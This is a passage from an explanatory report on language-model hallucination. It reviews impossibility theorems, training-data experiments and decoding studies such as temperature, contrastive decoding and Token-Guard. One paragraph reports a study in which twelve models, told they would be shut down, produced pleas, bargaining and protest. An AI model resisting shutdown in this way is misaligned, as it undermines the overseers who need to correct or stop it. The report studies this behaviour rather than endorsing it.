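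If its training answers are true, the Rote Memorizer never states a falsehood, because it returns nothing when it has no stored answer. In that respect it is more like the question-and-answer database discussed earlier than a language model. With so much data, hardly any question would remain unseen, so the result doesn't conflict with the bound for calibrated models. It does show that the diagonal argument cannot explain the errors people actually encounter. The proof leaves open whether a model that generalizes could reach a negligible error rate with a realistic amount of data.

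### What abstention changes

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, considers systems that may answer "yes", "no" or "abstain". Classical results already guarantee that a system limited to "yes" and "no" will sometimes be wrong, because no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A system that may abstain can avoid every error by always abstaining, so the question becomes how much it can answer. Imamura calls a system sound if its definite answers are never wrong, and says it covers a set of questions if it gives each of them a definite answer.

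His example is a formal theory of arithmetic. Its axioms prove some sentences, refute others and, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, leave some undecided. No program can answer "yes" to every provable sentence and "no" to every refutable one, and abstain only when the axioms settle nothing. If such a program existed, the sentences it answered "yes" to would form a set that includes everything provable and nothing refutable, and anyone could test whether a sentence belongs to the set by running the program. Logicians proved long ago that no set with such a test exists, and they therefore call the provable and refutable sentences computably inseparable.

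A sound system must therefore abstain on some questions that have definite answers. It must abstain on infinitely many of them, because a lookup table could fill any finite number of gaps. As with the diagonal argument, these questions may still have very little total probability.

The obstacle disappears if the program may run forever instead of abstaining. It can then search for a proof and a refutation at the same time and answer when it finds either, though it never answers on an undecided sentence. Imamura shows that even programs of this kind fail on harder pairs of sets. The obstacle doesn't arise in other subjects, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, where an algorithm can answer every question correctly. Imamura warns that this doesn't mean a deployed language model will do so.

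Any finite collection of questions is decidable too, since some program stores the right answers. The birthdays of everyone alive form such a collection, so computable inseparability cannot be why a model invents a birthday. Imamura's argument also does not depend on how a system works inside, so it applies to neural, symbolic and rule-based systems, and to a person insofar as a program could reproduce the person's answers.

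### Generating valid text without covering the language

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, require a system only to produce new valid strings, which is less demanding than answering a given question. An adversary chooses a language (an infinite set of strings) from a known list and reveals its strings one at a time. The system succeeds if, after some point, every new string it outputs belongs to the language. They prove that one system can succeed for every countable list of languages. Gold and Angluin had shown much earlier that identifying the language from the same examples is usually impossible.

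A toy list of languages shows the difference. Let the strings be whole numbers. L₀ contains 0 and everything above it, L₁ contains −1 and everything above it, L₂ starts at −2, and so on. The list also includes Z, which contains all whole numbers. If the examples so far are 3, −7, 12 and 0, the language could be L₇, any later one, or Z. No number of examples can rule out Z. But a generator can output 13, then 14, without identifying the language, because these numbers belong to every language on the list.

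Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm finds safe strings of this kind for any list. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, explains why the generator can't just use the first language on the list that fits the examples. If Z comes first, it always fits, and the generator could go on producing numbers like −1,000 even when the language is L₇. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes the remedy, which is to keep only a chain of languages that fit the examples, each contained in all those before it. If the list is Z, L₀, L₁ and so on, the chain is Z followed by L₇. The generator looks one place further down the list with each example and draws from the last language in the chain that it has reached. After nine examples it reaches L₇, and everything in L₇ is also in Z, so its output is valid whether the language is Z or L₇.

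This safety limits the generator's breadth. If the language is Z, then −8, −9 and infinitely many other numbers are valid, but once the generator has reached L₇, it outputs none of them until the adversary reveals a number below −7. Charikar and Pabbaraju report in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) that Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether a generator must sacrifice breadth to ensure validity. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas found that the two goals do conflict for what *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) describes as a large family of language models.

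The toy list shows why. Suppose a generator's range, the set of its possible outputs, always comes to match the adversary's language exactly. The adversary reveals numbers from L₀ until the range is exactly L₀. It then reveals −1 and continues with L₁ until the range is exactly L₁, then reveals −2, and so on. The adversary eventually reveals every integer, so its language is Z, but the generator's range is too small infinitely many times and so never settles on Z. A generator that settled on Z early would also fail, because the adversary could stay with L₀ forever and the generator would keep producing numbers outside L₀.

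The validity–breadth result applies to any learner, human or machine, that sees only valid examples. It describes a conflict similar to the one in the calibrated-model bound, but gives no error rate.

If errors were labelled in the toy list, learning that −7 is valid and −8 is not would identify L₇ at once. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, summarizes a related theorem from *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025). Under that theorem, an automatic hallucination detector cannot succeed if it learns only from correct examples, but it can if experts also give it labelled errors. The limit therefore comes from learning from valid text alone. Pretraining mostly supplies text without error labels, but in post-training, developers can add judgements that an answer is wrong.

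According to Charikar and Pabbaraju, Kleinberg and Mullainathan had an algorithm for a finite list of languages that needs only a fixed number of distinct examples, whichever language the adversary chooses. Researchers have continued to vary the setting, and *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) covers learners with limited memory.

### An impossibility theorem about combining knowledge

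Karpowicz's own theorem concerns how a model combines what its parts have learned. He pictures the parts as bidders in an auction for influence over the answer. They might be attention heads, the units in a transformer that each draw information from earlier tokens in their own way. He proves that, under certain conditions, no procedure for combining their reports has all four of these properties:

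- Each part does best by reporting its knowledge truthfully, whatever the others report.
- The payments to and from the parts add up to zero.
- No part with relevant knowledge loses by taking part.
- The answer is the best one that the reported knowledge supports.

The proof rests on a result from the economics of auctions. If truthful reporting always pays and the answer is always the best available, each part's payment must follow a set formula, except for an amount that can depend only on the other parts' reports. For the payments to balance, these free amounts must add up to a particular total for every combination of reports. Suppose there are two parts, each can reveal or withhold one fact, and the total to cover is the number of distinct facts revealed:

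| Reports | Both parts hold the same fact | Each part holds a different fact |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reveals | 0 | 0 |
| Only part 1 reveals | 1 | 1 |
| Only part 2 reveals | 1 | 1 |
| Both reveal | 1 | 2 |
| Both − only part 1 − only part 2 + neither | −1 | 0 |

One free amount depends only on part 1's report and the other only on part 2's. The sum of two such amounts always gives zero in the last row. The payments can therefore balance when the parts hold different facts, but not when they hold the same one. Karpowicz calls this kind of shared knowledge "contested". With more than two parts, all of them must share the fact.

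Real models probably do not meet the theorem's premises. Karpowicz assumes that the parts' knowledge is statistically independent. He acknowledges that this is usually too strong for neural networks, but adds that the proof hardly relies on it. He also assumes that no single available answer expresses all the relevant truth. More seriously, attention heads do not choose what to report or collect payments. Karpowicz suggests several counterparts to the payments, such as training penalties and shares of attention, but leaves empirical tests to future work. If there is no reason for these counterparts to balance in a network, an imbalance is not a defect. The theorem's payments also balance if truthful reporting only has to be advantageous on average.

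A second version of the theorem is closer to how models work because the parts output probabilities. Suppose one part assigns the next token a probability of 0.9, another assigns it 0.1, and the model averages them to 0.5. The average of the parts' losses is 1.20, but the loss of the averaged prediction is only 0.69. Karpowicz treats the difference of 0.51 as confidence that the parts did not supply. The difference is the same whether the token begins a true statement or a false one. In his version for transformers, the difference also depends on how the analyst divides the network into channels, so dividing it another way changes the difference without changing the output.

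Karpowicz states that the theorem does not prove that any output must be false. He defines hallucination as excess confidence, which can accompany a correct answer, so the theorem does not establish hallucination in this report's sense. His opening example shows the difference. A model has information that two countries were negotiating a trade agreement, but not about how the talks ended. It could reply that they were negotiating and that it doesn't know the outcome. Karpowicz grants that this reply is truthful and uses the available knowledge, but he objects that users may find it unsatisfying, which is a matter of what people reward. Since auction theory began with human bidders, the theorem would also apply to a committee of experts who met its conditions.

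### Whether a transformer has to assert something

In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) attribute hallucination to how transformers in particular are built and trained. They write that the model "has no option to suspend, defer, or abstain; it must continue." In their account, attention makes each new token fit the earlier ones, and pretraining rewards text that resembles human writing. Fine-tuning then rewards complete answers and penalizes refusals. Drawing on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, they argue that people understand language through lived time, mood and practical concern, which rule out some continuations in advance. By contrast, they say, a transformer has only relations between tokens, so it may explain what Aristotle learned from Galileo even though Galileo was born nearly nineteen centuries after Aristotle died.

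The program must pick a token at each step until the text ends, but those tokens can spell out "I don't know", as in the birthday example. It can also stop by picking the token that marks the end of the text.

Ackermann and Emanuilov could reply that writing "I don't know" is not the same as suspending judgement, because the words are just another fluent sentence and nothing in the architecture makes them appear when the model lacks the answer. That is a better argument, and it is right about the architecture, but whether training can teach a model to say "I don't know" when it lacks the answer is an empirical question. Base models are well calibrated on short factual answers, which suggests that their probabilities contain information that training could use. Ackermann and Emanuilov also blame fine-tuning for part of the pressure to answer and recommend research on training that rewards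 abstaining, which would make little sense if the architecture ruled abstention out.

Ackermann and Emanuilov's evidence from GPT-4 consists of seven prompts with one output each. One prompt puts a flashlight in a drawer and batteries on a shelf, and the model replies that the flashlight is on the shelf. This is a clear error, but one output can't show how often the model makes it. Other outputs are not factual errors. In one prompt, John meets Sarah at a station and hands her something, and the model continues the story by making it an assignment she had requested by email. They consider this socially inappropriate, but the events are possible.

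They concede that current models are less likely to describe Aristotle as a student of Galileo, but say that reinforcement learning and retrieval merely mask the underlying fault. If every improvement counts as masking, no improvement could count against the theory. They do propose a fairer test, running benchmarks on base models without retrieval or reinforcement learning to see whether errors cluster in the areas the theory predicts, such as the order of events and the use of objects.

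Ackermann and Emanuilov also tested identity instability. They told twelve models that they would soon be shut down, with ten trials per condition, and used an automatic scorer to look for pleas, bargaining and protest. Adding a fictional history of the model's reasoning increased such language in ten of the twelve models, while a reminder that the model has no self, goals or continuity reduced it in most of them. They attribute the pleas to the influence of human writing about survival, which seems plausible. But if a short reminder in the prompt can weaken the effect, the architecture alone does not determine which character the model presents.

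## Experiments that vary the training data

If hallucination comes from fitting a model to limited text, changing the text should change the error rate even when the sampling rule stays the same. Miao and Kearns tested this in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025; published in PNAS in February 2026). They varied the monofact rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, and measured how often the resulting models stated falsehoods.

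### Film facts with controlled frequencies

The facts came from the film database IMDb, and each had six parts: an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. For example, Timothée Chalamet starred in *Dune: Part Two*, directed by Denis Villeneuve. Naming Christopher Nolan as the director would be a hallucination.

Miao and Kearns copied each fact a random number of times, drawing the number from a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a value exceeds x is 1/x^γ for an adjustable γ. With γ = 1, one fact in ten gets more than 10 copies and one in a hundred gets more than 100. With γ = 3, only one in a thousand gets more than 10. They then drew 10,000 training statements at random from the copies. Raising γ therefore changes the training set from one in which a few facts recur many times to one in which nearly every fact appears once.

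In one experiment, researchers trained bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before it, and had each model generate 10,000 statements by sampling from its learned probabilities. Hallucination rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50% as the monofact rate, the share of facts that appear only once in the training data, rose from 0% to 100%.

A bigram model predicts each item in a statement from only the item before it. If an actor appears in only one training statement, only one co-star can follow, so the model often reproduces much of that statement. But it predicts the year from the genre alone, so after "drama" it may give the year of any drama in the training set. Some of its errors therefore come from its short context, like the trigram errors described earlier. Miao and Kearns report that models with longer contexts hallucinate less, but that their hallucination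 rates have the same relationship to the monofact rate.

The experiment tests Kalai and Vempala's bound for calibrated models, which subtracts miscalibration from the monofact rate. The bound therefore allows a 50% hallucination rate at a 100% monofact rate if miscalibration is about 50% or more, and miscalibration did rise with the monofact rate. Miao and Kearns did not try to check the inequality strictly, and the exact coefficients they looked for varied with the model and the data. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the effect better than any formula for predicting error rates.

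Miao and Kearns varied how often facts recur in the training data and kept the sampling rule fixed, so their result shows that recurrence causally affects how often the model errs. The result also counts against the claim that hallucination is intrinsic to sampling, since models that sampled at random almost never hallucinated when their training facts recurred often. However, changing γ also changes how many different facts the training set contains, and the film experiment does not separate that effect from the effect of singletons (facts that appear only once).

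The same pattern appeared in four transformers, two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, fine-tuned on synthetic biographies. Each biography gave a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer, and the monofact rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower rates led to faster learning, fewer hallucinations and better recall. These models are small and old by current standards, and their fine-tuning did not teach them to abstain. The experiments provide no evidence on sycophancy, because no prompt included a user's opinion.

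### Repeating examples on purpose

Miao and Kearns repeated a small random subset of training examples, a method they call selective upweighting. Developers usually remove duplicates instead. In the bigram models, upweighting about 6% of the training statements halved hallucination in some cases. Upweighting every statement had no effect, because it left the relative frequencies unchanged.

For the biographies, they trained T5-Small on data with a monofact rate of 27.65%. Two-thirds of the way through the run, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times. Hallucination fell by roughly 40%, while miscalibration rose.

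Worse calibration reduces errors here because the extra probability goes to true statements from the training data, which leaves less for unseen statements, most of which are false. Worse calibration alone does not reduce errors, as the example of the model that put all its probability on 4 May shows.

The effect could also be described as a fall in the share of singletons in the data the model trains on. If 5 of every 100 examples appear ten times each, 100 examples become 145, and singletons make up about 18% of them, down from 28%. That is a drop of about a third, close to the drop in hallucination. Miao and Kearns treat the monofact rate as constant because they measure it before the repeats. The calculation is only suggestive, since the theorem assumes independent examples and repeated ones are not independent.

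Miao and Kearns measured accuracy separately, by giving the model prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is" and checking its most likely completion. The error rate on these prompts fell slightly after the repeats began, then returned to about its earlier level. Under ordinary training, the error rate kept falling slowly, while hallucination stayed higher. The model therefore ended up less accurate with upweighting than it would have been without it.

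The 40% reduction applies to biographies the model wrote freely, where it could write about familiar people more often. When a chatbot user asks for a particular person's birthday, the model can't choose whom to write about, and on questions of that kind upweighting did no better than ordinary training.

The best time to repeat examples also depended on the architecture:

| Models | Repeats early in training | Repeats late in training | Repeats at both stages |
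|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small and T5-Large | Little or no change in hallucination | Less hallucination | Little or no change |
| GPT-2 Medium and Large | 8–10% less hallucination | More hallucination | Little or no change |

GPT-2 is a decoder-only model, like most current chatbots, so its smaller improvement is probably more relevant. Miao and Kearns suggest that the two architectures' attention mechanisms absorb the repeated data differently. Neither their account of shifting confidence nor the calculation above predicts that late repeats would make GPT-2 worse.

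The paper's introduction reports that upweighting significantly reduced hallucination in 6 of 8 configurations, but the significance test it describes compares the models' calibration before and after the repeats, not their hallucination rates. The paper also warns that a model may start producing the repeated facts unprompted, and that heavy repetition could make it worse at learning general rules, such as those of arithmetic.

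### Facts that a model can partly infer

The film facts and biographies were largely arbitrary, as the theorem requires. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* describes experiments in which the training data give clues to facts they do not contain. The researchers fine-tuned two much larger models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b, to propose a material's chemical formula from a list of its elements, the desired properties and a crystal structure with the atoms' identities removed. They varied the share of singletons, defined as combinations of elements that appeared once in the training set, from 0% to 100%.

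They argue that many scientific facts are neither arbitrary nor systematic. For example, known chemistry makes some unseen formulas plausible without determining which are correct. If each plausible formula has a one-in-four chance of being correct, a model proposing such formulas will produce about three false ones for every correct one.

The researchers tested gpt-oss-20b on new materials from the same database snapshot as the training set. As the share of singletons rose, the model produced more correct new formulas and more false ones. The trend was similar with deterministic decoding, so it does not depend on random sampling.

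The result was different for materials that entered the database later. At least 98% of the model's output was outside the training set whatever the share of singletons, so that figure had little room to grow. Raising the share of singletons from 0% to 100% increased the chance of finding the correct formula within 16 attempts from 21.3% to 27.8%, and false formulas became less common. More singletons can therefore reduce errors when facts follow patterns and the questions differ from the training data. The scoring counted any formula that differed from the recorded one as false, even if it met the requirements.

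In another experiment, the researchers kept the number of different element combinations fixed at 5,000 and varied only how many appeared once. Correct discoveries still increased with the share of these singletons. The film experiment lacked this control, although the element experiment measured discoveries rather than hallucinations. The link between singletons and discoveries disappeared when the researchers trained on the same examples three or five times, which also made calibration worse, especially at high monofact rates.

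### Teaching a model new facts after pretraining

Fine-tuning can also make a model lose facts it learned in pretraining. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. They asked it each question 170 times, varying the example questions in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

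The model learned the unknown facts slowly. Stopping after 5 to 10 passes through the data did little harm, because the model had learned few of them by then. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions had fallen. A linear formula fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

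For a dataset that is half known and half unknown, the formula predicts 40.6% accuracy if the model learns only the known half and 36.4% if it learns everything. Measured accuracy on such a dataset fell by a similar amount, from 43.0% with early stopping to 38.8% after 50 passes.

Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". With early stopping, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22% of all test questions, but correct answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%.

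They suspected that learning unknown facts teaches a model to give answers it has no basis for. One reason was that the harm spread to types of question that were not in the fine-tuning data. They had tested only one model, but Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, have since reproduced the effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Accuracy on facts the model previously knew fell by about 15 percentage points, but stayed stable when they left the new facts out.

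Their next experiment points to a different cause. They taught a model the countries of invented places, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others with random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. With a million new facts, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the names were realistic, but by at most 4 when they were codes. If the harm came only from practice at answering without prior knowledge, the codes should have reduced accuracy as much. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar names, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the model towards placing Milan there too.

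In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) also found that similarity matters, in this case similarity of wording. After they trained a model on unknown facts about invented people, accuracy fell by about 26% on the same task, 17–19% on similarly worded tasks and about 6% on differently worded ones. Whether the tasks had the same meaning made little difference. Accuracy also fell more when every example of one type of fact, such as people's majors, was unknown than when the same number of unknown examples was mixed with known ones. The model's attention to the person's name decreased as its accuracy fell.

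Both groups found fixes that change the model itself. Dang and colleagues trained on unknown facts and then added known ones at the end. When the known facts made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, which penalizes the model for moving away from the output probabilities it had early in fine-tuning. This cut the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as before. They conclude that these hallucinations are "not an inevitable cost of factual learning".

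That conclusion covers only errors on questions the model could already answer. Self-distillation can keep a model from forgetting a birthday, but it can't supply one that was never in the training data. It also reduced forgetting on less artificial data. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset, accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary training and 1.7 points with self-distillation. Self-distillation did not lower the quality of the model's responses.

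## Experiments that vary the sampling

The data experiments changed what a model learned and kept the rule for picking each token fixed. Researchers can also change only that rule and keep the model, and therefore its token distribution, the same. As in the birthday example, greedy decoding should remove an error only when the most likely answer is true.

### Temperature and accuracy

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open-weight models at temperatures of 0 (greedy decoding), 0.4, 0.7 and 1. A program generated the documents from a database of known facts, so scoring required neither human judges nor another model. Some questions were about things the documents did not mention, and Roig counted specific answers to these as fabrications.

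Temperature 0 gave the highest accuracy in 60% of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Fabrication was lowest at a higher temperature in 53% of the 90 combinations, and Roig concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models. The count doesn't support this. Three of the four settings were above zero, so if temperature made no difference, one of those three would have the lowest fabrication about 75% of the time. Temperature 0 had the lowest fabrication in 47% of combinations, well above the 25% expected by chance.

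Changing the temperature had small effects in either direction. With documents of 32,000 tokens, the median difference in accuracy between a model's best and worst temperature was about 2 percentage points. Two identical servers running Qwen3 235B at temperature 0 differed by 2.4 points in fabrication, so gaps of this size can arise without any deliberate randomness. The choice of model mattered much more. At each model's most favorable setting, fabrication ranged from 1.2% for GLM 4.5 to 78% for Granite 4.0 H Tiny. With longer documents, greedy decoding made some models far more likely to generate text endlessly, up to 48 times as often as at temperature 1.

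Smaller studies also found little effect of temperature. In *MemoReason* (2026), OLMo-3-7B-Instruct answered 69.7% of questions about real facts correctly at temperature 0 and 69.4% at 0.5. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) scored answers by their similarity to a reference answer, and most models' scores changed by no more than 0.02 between temperatures 0 and 1. The exception was Falcon-7B, whose score on one dataset fell from 0.60 to 0.47, so random sampling can make some models' answers much worse. These studies mostly tested how models use information in the prompt, which is easier than recalling obscure facts such as a little-known person's birthday.

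Changing the temperature also failed to fix a different kind of error. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), researchers asked models to draw numbers from a specified distribution, such as a bell curve. The numbers failed a statistical test for the bell curve at every temperature from 0 to 2. At much higher temperatures, the numbers came closer to the specified distribution, but the models often failed to write them in the required format.

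### Confident errors before and after post-training

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested recall with 22,267 questions from the trivia collections PopQA and TriviaQA. They compared five base models with their post-trained versions, all using greedy decoding. They measured a model's confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The table counts wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95.

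| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Increase | Share of the post-trained model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14-fold | 11% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35-fold | 13% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 16-fold | 5% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10-fold | 5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 20-fold | 16% |

The decoding was greedy, so random sampling caused none of these errors. The base models also answered many questions wrongly, but they usually gave their wrong answers low probabilities, as calibrated models would.

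The paper's results conflict on whether post-training made the models less accurate overall. Mistral-7B's accuracy falls from 52% to 42% in the main results. In the breakdown by dataset, it rises from 29% to 38% on PopQA and from 45% to 60% on TriviaQA, while confident errors rise from 1,366 to 1,630. Both sets of results show a large increase in confident errors, but the exact ratios are less reliable.

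Part of the increase comes from the chat template. The post-trained Mistral-7B made 1,630 confident errors with the template and 864 without it, compared with 63 for the base model. Huang and colleagues conclude that the changed parameters account for most of the increase, but by their counts, 51% of the increase remains without the template in Mistral-7B, 34% in Qwen3-8B and 15% in LLaMA-3-8B.

Huang and colleagues also followed LLaMA-3.1-8B through Tülu 3, a post-training recipe with publicly available models from each stage. Confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after supervised fine-tuning, 621 after preference optimization with DPO, and 852 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They argue that DPO always rewards a wider gap between the preferred and rejected answers, even when the model hasn't learned the fact, so confidence can keep growing. Capping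 the gap reduced Mistral-7B's confident errors by 35% compared with ordinary DPO after eight passes through the preference data, but by only 2% after one pass.

### Asking the same question again

Huang and colleagues next took 1,000 confident errors from the post-trained Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B and sampled ten new answers to each question at several temperatures.

| Temperature | Same false answer, Mistral-7B | Same false answer, Qwen3-8B | Right answer, Mistral-7B | Right answer, Qwen3-8B |
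|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 94.2% | 96.1% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.6% | 86.8% | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| 0.7 | 68.4% | 72.3% | 7.1% | 5.9% |
| 1.0 | 44.1% | 49.5% | 12.4% | 10.8% |

Adding nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 at temperature 0.7 changed these figures by less than one point. So at commonly used temperatures, most new samples repeated the original falsehood.

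Huang and colleagues write that a temperature of 1 makes the answers more varied without recovering the correct one, but in their own figures the correct answer appears more often at each higher temperature. This doesn't support using a high temperature, because they chose only questions that the model had answered wrongly at temperature 0, where more randomness could only help. They didn't count the correct answers that the same randomness would lose on other questions.

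Selecting confident errors also makes repetition likely. Correct answers in the full question set average 4.5 tokens. A false answer of that length with a confidence of 0.95 has a total probability of 0.95^4.5, or about 0.79, so sampling at temperature 1 should repeat it at least 79% of the time. The reported figures of 44% and 50% are much lower. The false answers may have been longer, or the figures may measure something else, since the paper describes the 68.4% as a share of errors in one place and a share of generations in another. Huang and colleagues also did not resample the less confident errors, which make up 84–95% of the post-trained models' mistakes and probably vary more.

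For obscure facts, the right answer often ranked low in the token distribution. When Mistral-7B made a confident error on PopQA, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 42. The median was 6 on TriviaQA, which has more questions about well-known subjects. Across both collections, the wrong token's raw score was on average 9.8 higher than the right token's. At temperature 1, a gap of that size makes the wrong token about 18,000 times as likely as the right one.

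### Contrastive decoding

Some decoding rules try to find better answers by using more than the model's ordinary probabilities. Contrastive decoding runs a model twice at each step, once normally and once under conditions meant to provoke hallucination. In models that describe images, the second run might receive a picture obscured by noise. The program then combines the raw scores:

new score = (1 + α) × normal score − α × score from the degraded run

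Suppose a photograph shows a cup but no fork. The normal run gives "fork" a score of 3.0 and "cup" a score of 2.8. The degraded run relies more on what usually appears on tables, and gives "fork" 3.2 and "cup" 1.5. With α = 1, the new score is 2.8 for "fork" and 4.1 for "cup", so the correct word now scores higher.

Because subtraction can also promote absurd words, the program first removes every token whose normal probability is less than β times that of the most likely token. If β is 0.1 and the most likely token has a probability of 0.5, every token below 0.05 is removed. At β = 1, only the most likely token remains, which is greedy decoding.

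*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the benefit comes from the subtraction or the filter. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters described 500 photographs. The table gives the percentage of captions that mention an object not in the photograph, with β = 0.1 wherever the filter applies.

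| Decoding rule | LLaVA-v1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Contrast with a noisy image | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Contrast with the least informative parts of the image | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Filter without contrast | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding did best in every model. In Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, the filter alone also beat both contrastive methods. In LLaVA, contrast with the least informative parts of the image did slightly better than the filter alone, but replacing the subtraction with random noise of similar size gave about the same score, 51.5. The subtraction raised the scores of hallucinated objects more often than it lowered them in all three models and with every contrastive method tested.

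These results come from fairly small models, and the scoring covers only 80 kinds of object. Still, they suggest that the gains reported for contrastive decoding in earlier studies came largely from reducing randomness.

DoLa, a related method for text, contrasts the scores from a model's last layer with those from an earlier layer. When Huang and colleagues required it to keep at least 97% of correct answers, it removed 8.3% of confident errors.

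### Checking each token during generation

Token-Guard, which Zhu, Rong and Luo (2026), in *Token-Guard*, introduced, adds a series of checks to decoding. It scores each candidate token by combining the token's probability with its similarity to the text so far, as measured in the network's internal representations:

score = 0.6 × similarity + 0.4 × probability

The program discards tokens that score below 0.4 and groups the rest into segments. It accepts segments that score at least 0.75, discards those below 0.55, and has the model rewrite the weakest part of any in between. It then assembles the segments into an answer and replies "cannot answer" if the result still falls short after further attempts.

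Zhu and colleagues tested Token-Guard mainly on questions about supplied passages. They measured F1, the word overlap between an answer and a reference answer. Average F1 rose from 28 to 51 with Llama-3.1-8B and from 44 to 54 with Qwen3-8B. In one example, a sports report described a player who rushed for 148 yards in the first half and scored on a 61-yard run. When asked how many yards he scored, other methods produced 148 or a response that the passage was insufficient, whereas Token-Guard produced 61.

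F1 does not measure how often a model states falsehoods. Some of Token-Guard's improvement also came from its special prompt, since removing it lowered average F1 from 56 to 44 on two datasets. The method is not purely internal, because its final stage compares the answer with "relevant knowledge sources".

The checks are poorly suited to catching the errors that Huang and colleagues found. A false token with a probability of 0.95 already has 0.38 of the 0.40 it needs to pass, so a similarity of just 0.04 is enough. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot supply missing knowledge. With Qwen3-8B, it beat the best competing method by 7.8 points on American football reports but by only 0.8 on questions about COVID-19.

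### Whether errors compound

Lamba and colleagues point out that greedy decoding can still carry an early mistake through the rest of a text, because each token depends on the ones before it. In 2023 Yann LeCun argued that errors of this kind make long outputs unreliable. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) gives his argument in its usual form. If each token has an independent probability e of being wrong, a text of n tokens is entirely right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. For 500 tokens, that is 0.7% when e is 0.01 and 61% when e is 0.001.

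The formula can hold even if errors at different tokens are not fully independent. The chance that a text contains no errors is the product of each token's chance of being right given that all the earlier tokens were right, so what happens after the first error doesn't matter. But the formula assumes that the risk is the same at every token and that the model never corrects a mistake.

The risk of error is uneven because most tokens complete a word or a common phrase, and only a few determine a factual claim. If 25 of the 500 tokens each have a 1% risk of error and the rest are almost certain to be right, the whole text is right 78% of the time. Huang and colleagues describe this pattern in names, where the first token determines which candidate is named and the remaining tokens follow with a probability close to 1. A false name of four tokens is therefore one mistake, although it would add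 four to a count of wrong tokens.

Such clusters matter when e is an average over all tokens. At a rate of 0.01, a 500-token text contains five wrong tokens on average. If wrong tokens always come in groups of five, texts contain one group on average, and about 37% of texts contain none.

Correction would change the result even more. If, at each token, the model makes a new error with probability 0.01 and corrects an existing one with probability 0.1, the chance that an uncorrected error is present levels off at 0.01 ÷ 0.11, or about 9%, as the text gets longer.

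How well models correct themselves depends on the task. *Beyond Exponential Decay* cites evidence that error rates fall at some points in a sequence. It also observes that sampling several answers and taking the most common one improves reasoning, which would be surprising if every attempt accumulated errors at the same rate. The method helps less with recall, because a model that lacks a fact tends to make the same error each time.

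Huang and colleagues found that self-correction worked poorly for recall. When they asked a model to review its answers, it removed 4.9% of the confident errors but lost about 19% of the correct answers. A Tülu 3 model kept only 1.9% of its correct answers, mostly because it replaced them with abstentions. By contrast, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded at counting letters, where it could check each step against the word it was given.

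Direct measurements of accuracy along an output also give mixed results. *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (2026) tested small models trained to add numbers. A standard transformer was almost equally accurate throughout the answer, while several recurrent designs fell to 8–10% accuracy in the last quarter. All of these models wrote one token at a time, so generating tokens this way does not alone determine how quickly errors build up.

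*Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) found that GPT-2's error in estimating a sentence's probability increased with length by more than the sum of its average token errors. However, a misjudged probability does not necessarily lead to a false statement. Krishnamurthy reports analyses that fall between these results, in which deviations in meaning carry through a text without growing or shrinking much.

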